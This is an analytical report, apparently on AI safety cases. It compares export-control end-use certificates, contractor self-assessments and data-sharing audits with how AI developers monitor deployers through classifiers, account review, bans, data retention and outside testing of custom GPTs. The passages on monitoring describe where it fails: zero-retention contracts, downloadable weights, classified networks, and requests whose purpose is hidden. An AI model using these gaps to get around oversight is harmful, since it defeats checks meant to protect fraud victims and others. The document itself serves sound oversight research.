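A reform task force finished its review on September 11. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. At the start of December 2026, CMMC is still in Phase I, with self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections. The original clause and the False Claims Act remain in force. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* argues that the pause may increase the legal risk of inaccurate scores, because the department now relies more on the scores.

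### How much a self-reported score is worth

The value of a perfect score depends on how many non-compliant firms also report one, which the department cannot determine from the scores alone. Suppose 40 of 100 suppliers meet every requirement and report 110. If 30 of the other 60 also report 110, the department sees 70 perfect scores, of which 57% are true. If six of the 60 do, it sees 46, of which 87% are true.

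Checking a random sample would help distinguish the two situations. Among 30 suppliers with perfect scores, assessors would expect to find about 13 false scores in the first situation and four in the second. At $105,000 each, 30 assessments would cost about $3 million, compared with more than $10 billion for 100,000 firms. The sample would not identify non-compliant suppliers outside it, but it would let the department estimate how far to trust the scores it already holds. Repeating the check at each tier would show whether scores deserve less trust further down the supply chain.

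An AI developer that relies on its deployers' promises is in a weaker position than the Defense Department. It has no system for scoring deployers and no equivalent of the False Claims Act's rewards for whistleblowers, and developers seldom use whatever audit rights they have. AI restrictions may also be harder to enforce, because a deployer may earn money from the use that the developer forbids. A defense subcontractor such as a plating shop does not want intruders on its network, so its interests largely match the department's, and its failures come mostly from cost, ignorance or neglect.

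A safety case should not treat a deployer's signature alone as evidence of compliance. If the developer has checked a random sample of deployers, the safety case can use the compliance rate from that sample, with a margin for sample size, but only for deployers of the same kind. A sample of large software firms that buy directly from the developer would be weak evidence about a small firm three contracts down the chain.

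## End-use certificates and re-export clauses in export control

Export control relied on signed promises long before AI developers did. When a government lets a company sell missiles or advanced chips abroad, it asks the buyer to promise how it will use them. The goods then go to a country where the exporting state's inspectors and courts have little power.

### Who signs and what they promise

An end-use certificate is a buyer's signed statement of who will use exported goods and for what. It often includes a re-export clause, in which the buyer promises not to pass the goods on without permission. Suppose an army wants anti-tank missiles from a foreign manufacturer. Its defense ministry signs the certificate, and the manufacturer submits it with an application for an export licence. Officials of the exporting state may check the buyer before they grant the licence, for example by confirming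 that the warehouse named in the application exists. After delivery they may visit the warehouse and count the missiles. If some are missing, the exporting state can refuse further licences and prosecute anyone responsible who is within its jurisdiction.

Some of these promises are between governments. The United States sells many weapons directly to other states, which accept conditions on how they use, transfer and guard the weapons. According to the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), US law bars further sales to a state that has substantially violated these conditions. The bar lasts until the President determines that the violation has stopped and the state gives satisfactory assurances that it will not recur.

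In other cases a government makes private exporters obtain the promise. Since March 2024, the law firm Fieldfisher explains, EU exporters have had to put a "no re-export to Russia" clause in contracts for certain aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and "common high priority items", which include electronics of the kind found in Russian weapons. The duty comes from Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, which sets out EU trade sanctions against Russia. The article is meant to stop goods from reaching Russia through third countries. The European Commission's *“No re-export to Russia” clause* (2024) notes that many exporters already used such clauses voluntarily.

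The Commission also supplied a template, which the National Law Review reproduces. In it, the buyer promises not to sell the goods to Russia, directly or indirectly, and to use "best efforts" to protect the purpose of that promise. Anthropic's former duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make users comply was similar. The Commission also wants the contract to include a right of termination and a noticeable financial penalty, according to the advisory firm Baker Tilly.

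Under Article 12g, the buyer promises the exporter, not a government, that it won't re-export the goods to Russia. A second buyer is bound only if the first passed the clause on. If the goods do reach Russia, the exporter has to claim the penalty from a customer whose purchase earned the exporter money.

### Who checks, and how often

Three US programs check what foreign buyers do with their purchases. Blue Lantern, run by the State Department, covers weapons that private companies export under licence. The department compares the parties on each application with a watch list of about 295,000 names. According to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, department staff reviewed 173,514 matches in fiscal year 2025 and began checks on just over 390 authorizations or applications. They closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavorable.

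A buyer can receive an unfavorable result without having diverted anything. The most common reason, in 55 cases, was a refusal to cooperate. In 20 cases staff could not confirm the order or the receipt of the goods, and in five the buyer had no secure storage. In nine, staff could not confirm that the foreign party existed. That failure makes a certificate worthless, and a check before shipment can catch it.

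The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly six checks for every 100 applications. The ratio is approximate because the two periods differ, BIS does not approve every application, and it can also check exports that needed no licence.

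The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program covers weapons that the US government itself supplies. Embassy staff must make at least one routine check each quarter, and they usually combine it with other work. One official noticed markings on US-supplied vehicles suggesting that the army had moved them to an unauthorized unit. For more sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices, staff inspect the storage site and check serial numbers every year.

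War disrupts these inspections. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Pentagon had records for 44% of the items under enhanced monitoring in Israel from November 2024, down from 69% before the war. In Ukraine, the DoD Inspector General found that staff could carry out only limited serial-number inventories up to June 2023. The Intercept (2025) reports that later reviews found marked improvement there after the United States added staff.

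Even a complete inventory would miss some violations. GAO found in 2022 that the Defense Department's monitoring was not designed to detect whether weapons were used for unauthorized purposes. An inspector can confirm that a helicopter is at its base but not how its crew used it last week. AI usage restrictions also mostly concern purpose, so a developer that copied this kind of inspection would learn little about compliance.

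### What happens after a suspected breach

By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 incidents that might have violated US arms agreements. The State Department, which is supposed to investigate them, had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. The tracking system had no information on the status or findings of an investigation for 76 of these incidents. The State Department had received 23 of the 53 cases still open more than three years earlier.

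GAO selected 12 incidents for closer review, each involving a different country. While those incidents were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries. GAO chose the incidents for variety, and some may have been minor, so the figure does not show that the government routinely rewards violators. But officials could easily have approved a sale without knowing about the investigation, because the State Department seldom recorded or shared its findings.

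One of the 12 concerned an aircraft that a foreign partner might have used for unauthorized purposes. The State Department decided that this was not a violation because the sale agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. Vague AI policies carry the same risk. A Defense Department official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the partner.

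The United States sometimes responds to unauthorized transfers. After one, the State Department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there.

### Why 27% is not a violation rate

The State Department uses its watch list to pick suspicious transactions for Blue Lantern checks, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary transactions. Suppose an agency issues 10,000 licences a year, checks the 350 most suspicious and finds 95 unfavorable, or 27%. It would publish the same 27% whether 1% or 10% of the other 9,650 would also have failed a check, but the overall rate would be 1.9% in the first case and 10.6% in the second.

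Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The unfavorable share was more than one-third in fiscal year 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The drop to 27% could mean that buyers behaved better, but the State Department also began about a third more checks than the year before, and the larger set probably included some cases that looked less suspicious. Regional figures swing even more. The unfavorable share in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50% in a year, but the region accounted for only 4% of new checks, or about 16.

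Targeting still makes sense if the aim is to stop bad shipments. In the example with an overall rate of 1.9%, an agency that picked its 350 checks at random would expect to find about seven failures instead of 95. It could also split its checks between the two methods. If it picked 60 at random and all came back clean, it could be 95% confident that the overall rate was below 5%. An AI developer that investigates only the accounts its software flags faces the same choice, and its safety case should not present the share of violators among flagged accounts as a rate for all customers.

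### Two consignments of Swiss ammunition

Switzerland bans arms exports to countries at war, and for many years it required buyers to sign a declaration that they would not re-export Swiss arms without Swiss consent. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany wanted to give Ukraine 12,400 rounds of Swiss ammunition that it had bought decades earlier for the Gepard anti-aircraft tank. Switzerland refused in June 2022 and again in November. In the second refusal, *No approval for the transfer of Swiss war materiel to Ukraine* (2022), the Swiss economics department (EAER) cited both neutrality law and the country's War Materiel Act.

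Switzerland also turned down Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland eases arms export rules as its industry is shunned by Europe*. Denmark had asked to send 22 armored vehicles. Switzerland could not physically stop any of these countries. Germany kept its promise even though it badly wanted to send the ammunition, which is good evidence that a re-export clause can change behavior.

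It is less clear why buyers obeyed the clause. Fear of losing future Swiss supplies can't have been the whole explanation, because the Netherlands responded by halting its purchases and Germany excluded Swiss manufacturers from a large order. Germany also attaches re-export conditions to its own weapons, and ignoring Switzerland's would have weakened them.

Even while the restriction was in force, Swiss firms could supply parts to European arms makers whose finished weapons might later go to Ukraine, according to *Ukraine*, a statement from the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO).

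The second consignment was 645,000 rifle cartridges, which the manufacturer SwissP Defence delivered in July 2023 to UMO, a private Polish reseller of military and police equipment. Their contract allowed UMO to resell the cartridges only in Poland, but UMO exported them to Ukraine four days later, according to Swissinfo. The Swiss authorities began to investigate only after Defense One reported the delivery that November. They concluded that UMO had broken its contract and barred further exports to the company, according to ABC News' *Switzerland bars exports to Polish firm*.

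UMO denied breaking any law and argued that Switzerland had handed control of the goods to Polish law, according to ABC News' *Polish company denies that it broke the law*. Switzerland has since required private companies abroad to give a written declaration, according to The Swiss Times' *More caution when exporting weapons to a private company* (2024). A declaration may make a reseller more careful, but it would not have given inspectors time to act within four days.

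Better drafting would not have made the second clause work, because "only in Poland" is about as clear as a restriction can be. Germany had a known stock of ammunition and a public reputation to protect. UMO's business was reselling what it bought, and its own government supported arming Ukraine. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, but an AI developer's customers include many more companies like UMO than governments like Germany's.

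Switzerland's strictness also hurt its arms trade. Its arms exports fell by 258 million francs, or 27%, in 2023, although the end of a 194-million-franc contract with Qatar may explain most of that. One Swiss lawmaker complained that neighboring countries "no longer buy from us", as Revill reported for Reuters.

The Swiss parliament loosened the export law in December 2025, and 54.3% of voters approved the change on November 29, 2026. *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that buyers will no longer need Swiss consent for every re-export, though the government can still require it for reasons of foreign policy, neutrality or security. Direct deliveries to a country at war, such as Ukraine, remain illegal, according to *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (Keaten, 2026). The re-export clause had restrained other governments,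 but Switzerland decided that it could not keep demanding it from every buyer.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smuggling is a concern even for advanced AI chips, which ought to be easier to control than rifle cartridges because they are valuable, physically traceable and made by very few companies. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls.

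Jensen Huang said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road", at the level of "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia's chips usually reach a data center inside another company's computers, which may stay in their boxes for weeks or months. The Associated Press's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) describes how Nvidia tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips. Huang said Megaspeed blocked some inspections, and Nvidia's general counsel then put the company on a no-sale list.

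Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. Huang had an obvious interest in saying that the problem arose several sales away from Nvidia, so his testimony is stronger evidence that smuggling occurs than that Nvidia could not have prevented it. His testimony also shows that a commercially powerful supplier may be unable to find out what a customer has done with its goods.

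A buyer's promise offers no protection if the seller is part of the scheme. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. BIS calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The defendants could face up to 20 years in prison if convicted, a far heavier penalty than any AI developer can threaten.

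A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power from a data center abroad. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, raised reports of such use in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A data center that rents out its chips this way could pass any serial-number check, because every chip is where the buyer said it would be.

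A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion.

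The rule covers later changes of use, even if whoever now holds the chips had no part in the original sale. A contract can't normally bind someone who had no part in it, which is why OpenAI's terms may never reach the hospital nurse. But the licence requirement applies only if the person who supplies or transfers the chips knows about the prohibited use, and a data center that asks its customers few questions will have little to tell its supplier. The rule is only two weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

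### How AI models compare

Export promises are easier to enforce when there are few buyers, inspectors can find the goods, the buyer wants to keep dealing with the supplier, and a state can punish a breach. AI models meet these conditions to very different degrees, depending on whether customers use a model on the developer's servers or have their own copy.

| What the supplier provides | Can the supplier trace it? | Does the holder still need the supplier? | Main response to a breach |
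|---|---|---|---|
| Gepard ammunition held by Germany | Yes, it is a known stock in one country | Partly, since Germany can buy elsewhere | Refusal of future exports |
| Cartridges sold to a Polish reseller | Not reliably after resale | Only for further Swiss supplies | Ban on further exports |
| AI chips in a foreign data center | Yes, if the owner lets inspectors in | Yes, for newer chips | No-sale list and prosecution |
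| Access to a model on the developer's servers | The model never leaves, but its answers do | Yes, for every request | Suspension of the account |
| A downloadable copy of a model | No | No | Legal action, if the developer can identify the user |

A developer that runs its own model has more power over future supply than Switzerland had, because a software firm using the model needs the developer for every user request, whereas Germany could fire its old ammunition without Swiss help. But where one answer is enough to cause harm, suspending the firm's access comes too late, as does a post-shipment check on cartridges that have already left Poland.

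A developer may also have too many users to inspect individually. The State Department began fewer than 400 Blue Lantern checks in a year, while a developer may have millions of users, most of whom it knows only through a deployer. Human inspections like Blue Lantern's could cover a few high-risk deployers, such as those with reduced safeguards. For everyone else, the developer has to rely on software or the deployer.

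Copies of a model are harder to control than any of the physical goods. An inspector who counts missiles will notice if one is gone, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would not reveal it. Governments could add their own penalties, but the November rule removed the specific US export-control category for model weights, the files that make up a trained model. BIS had created the category in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would not enforce the regulation containing it.

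The closest AI equivalent to the German ammunition is a copy of a model that a developer entrusts to a large cloud company. The developer has only a few such partners, knows where their data centers are and expects to do business with them for years. A safety case could reasonably give some weight to such a partner's promise not to pass the model on, if the developer can also inspect how the partner stores the files and who can access them.

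## How developers monitor compliance and what they cannot see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers is better placed to monitor use than US weapons inspectors abroad, who can count a partner's weapons but usually cannot tell how the partner uses them. Every request and answer passes through the developer's servers, but what it can learn from this traffic depends on who sends it and how long the developer may keep it.

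### From classifier to ban

A firm might sell a writing tool built on Claude, and one user might ask it for a polite message telling bank customers to confirm their details, planning to use the message to defraud the people who receive it.

Classifiers check the request first. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), these are versions of Claude prompted or trained to recognize particular violations, and several can run at once during a conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that change how Claude answers. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the answer altogether. This request gives the classifiers little evidence of a violation, since a real bank might ask for the same message.

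Developers then look for patterns across an account. To monitor hacking and the use of Claude to operate computers, Anthropic summarizes interactions and then analyzes the summaries together. Two hundred messages in the names of 30 banks would look suspicious together, even if each one looked harmless.

People investigate the most severe cases. Anthropic's threat-intelligence staff compare an account's activity with normal use, check it against outside evidence such as industry reports, and watch forums where criminals may gather. User reports can also start an investigation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes them as one of two pillars of enforcement for the services it covers, alongside automated detection. But a fraud victim who has never used the writing tool may not know that a model wrote the message, and so may not report it.

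If Anthropic finds a violation, it can warn the account holder, suspend the account or close it. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the Usage Policy as one reason for a ban. Such a ban can prevent further harm, but it comes too late to prevent any harm from the first violation.

### What the writing tool hides

In this example, the account belongs to the software firm. The account's traffic mixes the fraudster's requests with those of thousands of honest users, who may well include a bank.

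| Step | What the developer works with | What the writing tool hides |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | The text of a conversation | The user's purpose and what they do with the answer |
| Account-level review | All the traffic on the firm's account | Which requests came from the same user |
| Human investigation | Flagged traffic and outside evidence | The user's name, payment details and other activity |
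| Warning, suspension or ban | The firm's account | The person the developer wants to stop |

Sending a code for each end user would fill the gap in the second row, but this is optional. Anthropic has also published advice for deployers on monitoring their own users. The basic steps include requiring registration and suspending repeat violators. More demanding steps include screening every prompt before it reaches Claude and having staff review any that are flagged. Customers on Amazon's cloud can store prompts and answers in their own account for later checks.

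These are all suggestions, so a firm that follows them may know far more about its users than Anthropic does, while another may know only an email address. A safety case that relies on deployers' monitoring therefore has to establish which deployers monitor their users.

### What the ban figures contain

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Earlier Anthropic reports extend the comparison to two years, with figures for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), the first half of 2025 (the August 2025 update) and the second half of 2025 (a later report).

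| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The totals include people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Someone in an unsupported country who asked for a recipe may therefore count the same as a fraudster. Readers cannot tell from the total whether the jump in 2026 came from more misuse, better detection, more users or a wave of automated sign-ups.

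The reversal rate roughly tripled in 2026, which suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes, but only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. A fraudster with a spare account has little reason to appeal, and an honest user may not bother. Assuming Anthropic decided the appeals correctly, it wrongly banned 42,000 accounts if every other ban was justified, or about 1.2 million if the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

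Anthropic's child-safety figures are more informative because they separate detection methods. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. About 84% came from matching uploaded files against databases of known abuse material, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. Only 193 concerned other conduct, such as grooming. Grooming may be rare on Claude, or it may be much harder to recognize than a known file.

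### Five conversations in 250,000

Judging how well monitoring works also requires knowing what share of all use breaks a rule. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) offers a rare estimate. The company used Anthropic Insights, software that groups conversations by topic, to analyze 250,000 conversations from one week, and found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules.

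If the percentage refers to the whole sample, that is about five conversations. With a count this small, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about two to twelve in 250,000. The choice of denominator changes the rate even more. About one conversation in 50,000 broke the rules overall, but only about 0.51% of conversations concerned elections or voting, and the rate among those was roughly one in 250.

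The estimate also comes from an ordinary week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, though it describes misuse as still rare. Claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer app, so a rate measured there may not hold for products that other firms build. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that when the company let outside researchers study usage through the same software, it left out data from business plans and from deployers' products.

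Rare violations take a lot of work to find. If 200 of 10 million conversations break a rule, a classifier that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations will flag 198 violations and about 10,000 harmless conversations. Only about 2% of its flags will be correct. A second check that keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones leaves about 188 violations and 100 harmless conversations, few enough for people to read.

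These figures depend on the two checks making different mistakes. If both use the same model, they may miss the same violations.

Suppose the developer then bans the 188 accounts responsible. It would report the same 188 bans if the classifier had also missed 2,000 violations of a kind it was not trained to recognize, but the share of violations caught would be less than 9% instead of 94%. The developer cannot calculate that share from the number of bans alone, because it also needs to know how many violations it missed.

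A developer could estimate the missing number by checking a random sample of conversations that the classifier did not flag. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 50,000 contains a violation, it would have to check about 150,000 and find no violations. At a minute each, that would take 2,500 hours. Software can read them faster but may miss the same violations as the classifier. The election estimate has the same weakness, because a request with a hidden purpose can look harmless to any software that has only the text.

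Testing the monitoring with planted violations, like the planted errors in the hospital's drafts, takes less work. If the developer's staff send 59 violations through test accounts and the developer catches all of them, it can be 95% confident that it catches more than 95% of violations like those.

### Testing the GPT Store from outside

Outsiders can't read a developer's logs, but they can test public products. OpenAI lets people configure their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, and publish them in its GPT Store. The people who build these GPTs are in effect small deployers. They should be easier to supervise than a software firm with its own app, because OpenAI hosts all their products.

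In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 custom GPTs in three categories that OpenAI's policies addressed: romance, cybersecurity and academic work. Their software found the GPTs, sent each one prompts designed to reveal violations, and had a language model judge the answers. Measured against human labels, the judge had an F1 score of 0.975. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are violations with the share of violations that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. They found signs of noncompliance in 58.7% of the GPTs.

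This is strong evidence that OpenAI was not fully enforcing its written rules in these categories. The researchers chose categories where they expected trouble, so the 58.7% figure does not apply to the whole store. The audit also doesn't show how often users received forbidden answers, because the prompts were tests. Rodriguez and colleagues traced most of the problems to the underlying models rather than to the builders' changes, so the audit partly measures how well OpenAI trained its models to refuse. It can't show what share of violators OpenAI had caught, because the researchers couldn't test any GPTs that the company had already removed.

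OpenAI's usage policies have also changed since the audit. They still forbid academic dishonesty, but the November 2026 version has no general ban on romantic chatbots, so repeating the audit today would require a new list of violations.

The OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (June 2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, reports that the study's findings led to the removal of some of the offending GPTs. The removals are encouraging for outside testing, but they also suggest that the store's own review had missed these violations.

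*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 Actions, OpenAI's term for the outside services that GPTs connect to. Several Actions collected information that OpenAI explicitly prohibited, such as passwords, and only 5.8% clearly disclosed the data they collected. Once a user's password reaches another company's server, OpenAI cannot observe what happens to it.

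### How long to keep the requests

Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store their prompts and answers. Classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but the developer cannot compare it with earlier exchanges from the same account. In August 2026, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff defended monitoring across requests, arguing that unusual activity is much easier to detect over hours or days, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*.

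On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). It argued that some attacks, such as espionage campaigns, become visible only across many requests.

Customers had serious objections. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many must follow rules about who may see legally privileged documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. A company that lets another supplier hold its data may also have to notify its own customers and amend their contracts. The privacy objection is stronger because violations are rare. In the example above, staff who read everything the first classifier flagged would read about 50 harmless conversations for each violation.

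Anthropic initially tried to address these concerns by restricting access. By default, none of its staff can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when automated systems flag possible harm, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep. These limits reduce the risk of casual snooping, but the data still leaves the customer's control, which some customers' rules may not permit.

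Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze the traffic for stolen credentials and for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They send flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic's *Covered models* describes a rollout in phases from fall 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of the models for which it had introduced the 30-day rule. During that period, a safety case could not claim that those customers' use of the two models was monitored over time.

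Sending flags to the customer works well if the customer is the victim. A bank whose employee has lost a password wants to know at once, and its security team can investigate better than an outsider could. The arrangement is much weaker if the customer is breaking the rules, or earns money from a user who is. The customer's review would then fail the process-safety test for an independent check.

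Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, an OpenAI system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text. Customers can keep the data on their own systems or have OpenAI store it under encryption keys that they control.

A customer would find it harder to ignore a problem that OpenAI also knows about. But without the text, OpenAI could not easily tell a real attack from a security firm's legitimate test, so it might have to ask the customer for an explanation or suspend the customer on little evidence. A developer could combine the two designs by sending the details to the customer and only an alert to itself, and requiring the customer to report its findings within a few days. The developer could then at least count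 the unanswered alerts.

None of these systems would check duties that leave no trace in the traffic, such as a nurse's review of a draft.

### Models on other people's computers

When customers use a model through a cloud provider, the developer may not receive the retained data. Anthropic says that data retained from Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud stays in the cloud provider's environment, and Microsoft does not share Azure customers' prompts with the developers whose models it sells. The cloud provider may know more than the developer about who the customer is and how it pays, but less about the newest forms of misuse. Neither company can compare a customer's activity across several clouds unless the companies share what they find.

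A developer receives no traffic from a model that others have downloaded and run themselves. The developer may learn of misuse from a news report, a police inquiry or a careless public post. Researchers can test public products built on the model, but they cannot test what a fraudster runs on a private computer. A safety case for downloadable weights should therefore give no credit for the developer's monitoring, even if the licence forbids fraud.

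Developers also can't see how their models are used on classified networks, because the government restricts who may see what happens there. The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, shows how little a developer may know. During the war, the US military used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

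The cause of that strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but that alone would not show that Claude helped select the school.

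The Next Web reported that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. His statement is evidence about what Anthropic knew, but it does not establish what caused the strike. It also does not establish whether anyone broke Anthropic's terms, because the company can agree on different restrictions with government customers.

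More than three months after the strikes began, the head of Anthropic could not say whether its model had contributed to one of the war's most widely reported civilian disasters. The Pentagon and Palantir presumably hold any records that could answer the question, and Anthropic would need their cooperation, or a contractual right, to see them.

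## Contractual audit rights and how rarely they are used

An audit right is a contractual right to inspect another party's records or operations to check compliance. An AI developer could use one to find out what its own logs don't record, such as whether clinicians read the drafts that a model writes for patients. But negotiation can reduce a seemingly broad right to very little, and its holder may never use it.

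### What an audit clause has to settle

For a developer to audit the firm that sells the drafting software, the contract clause must specify the notice period, the scope, how often the developer can visit, and who pays. Thirty days' notice is long enough for the firm to tidy up its records. A right to read documents is much less useful than a right to interview staff and test the software with planted errors. Access to the hospital is probably the hardest term to obtain, because it depends on the software firm's own contract with the hospital.

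Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a useful model. Under it, a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf must give the customer all the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and must "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections". The customer can send its own auditor. The company must also impose the same data-protection obligations on any subcontractor it hires, and it remains liable for the subcontractor's failures. But Article 28 does not require the customer to conduct an audit.

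Financial rules are stricter. Under the European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing, banks that outsource a critical function should secure full access to the provider's premises and unrestricted audit rights. Subcontractors must grant the same rights. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, puts similar requirements for IT services into law. It also requires financial firms to decide in advance, according to risk, how often they will audit a provider and what they will examine. If an AI developer adopted this rule, others could compare its audit plan with the audits it carried out.

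### From an inspection to a certificate

A provider with thousands of customers has good reasons to resist inspections, since each visit takes up staff time and could expose other customers' data. It may offer a report or certificate from an auditor it has hired, and allow a visit only if the report leaves a question unanswered. A small supplier may offer a completed questionnaire instead.

A questionnaire is a self-report and has the weaknesses that the US Defense Department found in its contractors' scores. A certificate adds an outside check, as the department's certification scheme was meant to, but the provider usually chooses what the certificate covers. A software company's security certificate might show that the company protects its passwords and backups, but not whether anyone reviews medical advice. Under the banking guidelines, banks may use certificates, but for critical functions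 they should not rely on them alone over time and should keep the right to do their own audits.

The guidelines also allow pooled audits, in which several customers share one audit team. If 40 banks use the same cloud company, it can host one thorough inspection instead of 40 hurried ones. AI developers could likewise pool their audits of a software firm that uses several of their models. They would need an independent auditor because they are competitors, and agreeing on the questions would take some work because their policies differ.

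### How often anyone uses the right

No reliable general figure exists for how often customers exercise audit rights, because most audits are private and the parties seldom have to report them. Surveys by firms that sell audits or compliance software are not a reliable substitute. These firms profit from alarming results, and a company that only emails its suppliers a questionnaire can truthfully answer that it "assesses" them.

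Health data in England is an exception, because the body that supplies the data publishes its audits. Until early 2023 that body was NHS Digital, which gave companies, universities and health-service organizations access to patient records. Each recipient signed a contract and an agreement that specified what the data could be used for, where it could be stored and who could see it.

In 2022 the journalist Esther Oxford examined seven years of these audits for The BMJ, a medical journal. *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (2022), the journal's press release carried by Medical Xpress, reports that hundreds of organizations had breached their agreements. Digital Guardian, a data-security vendor, says in its summary of the investigation that NHS Digital had audited 33 organizations in the previous 12 months and found all of them in breach.

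Some audits followed a warning, so the 33 were not a random sample. NHS Digital audited the Belfast Health and Social Care Trust, for example, after the trust disclosed that it had passed data about trial participants to six organizations between 2015 and 2018. The same result from a random sample would show with 95% confidence that more than nine in ten recipients were in breach.

Thirty-three audits a year is also a small number, because hundreds of organizations receive such data, according to the campaign group medConfidential. If there were 500, each could expect an audit about once every 15 years.

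### What the breaches were and who lost access

Many breaches may have been minor. NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits* gives the example of a recipient that stores data at a different secure location from the one in its agreement. If the new location meets the same requirements, the recipient only has to amend the agreement.

Other breaches were serious. Local health commissioners let Virgin Care, a private healthcare company, receive sensitive, identifiable patient data without NHS Digital's permission. NHS Digital's auditors could not get access to the company for several weeks, and the company refused to delete the data. Patient Safety Learning (2022) adds that the data included mental health records and that there was no data-sharing contract. Virgin Care said it had "robust data protection in place". Another NHS Digital audit found that the recipient had shared data with commercial organizations,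 which its agreement prohibited.

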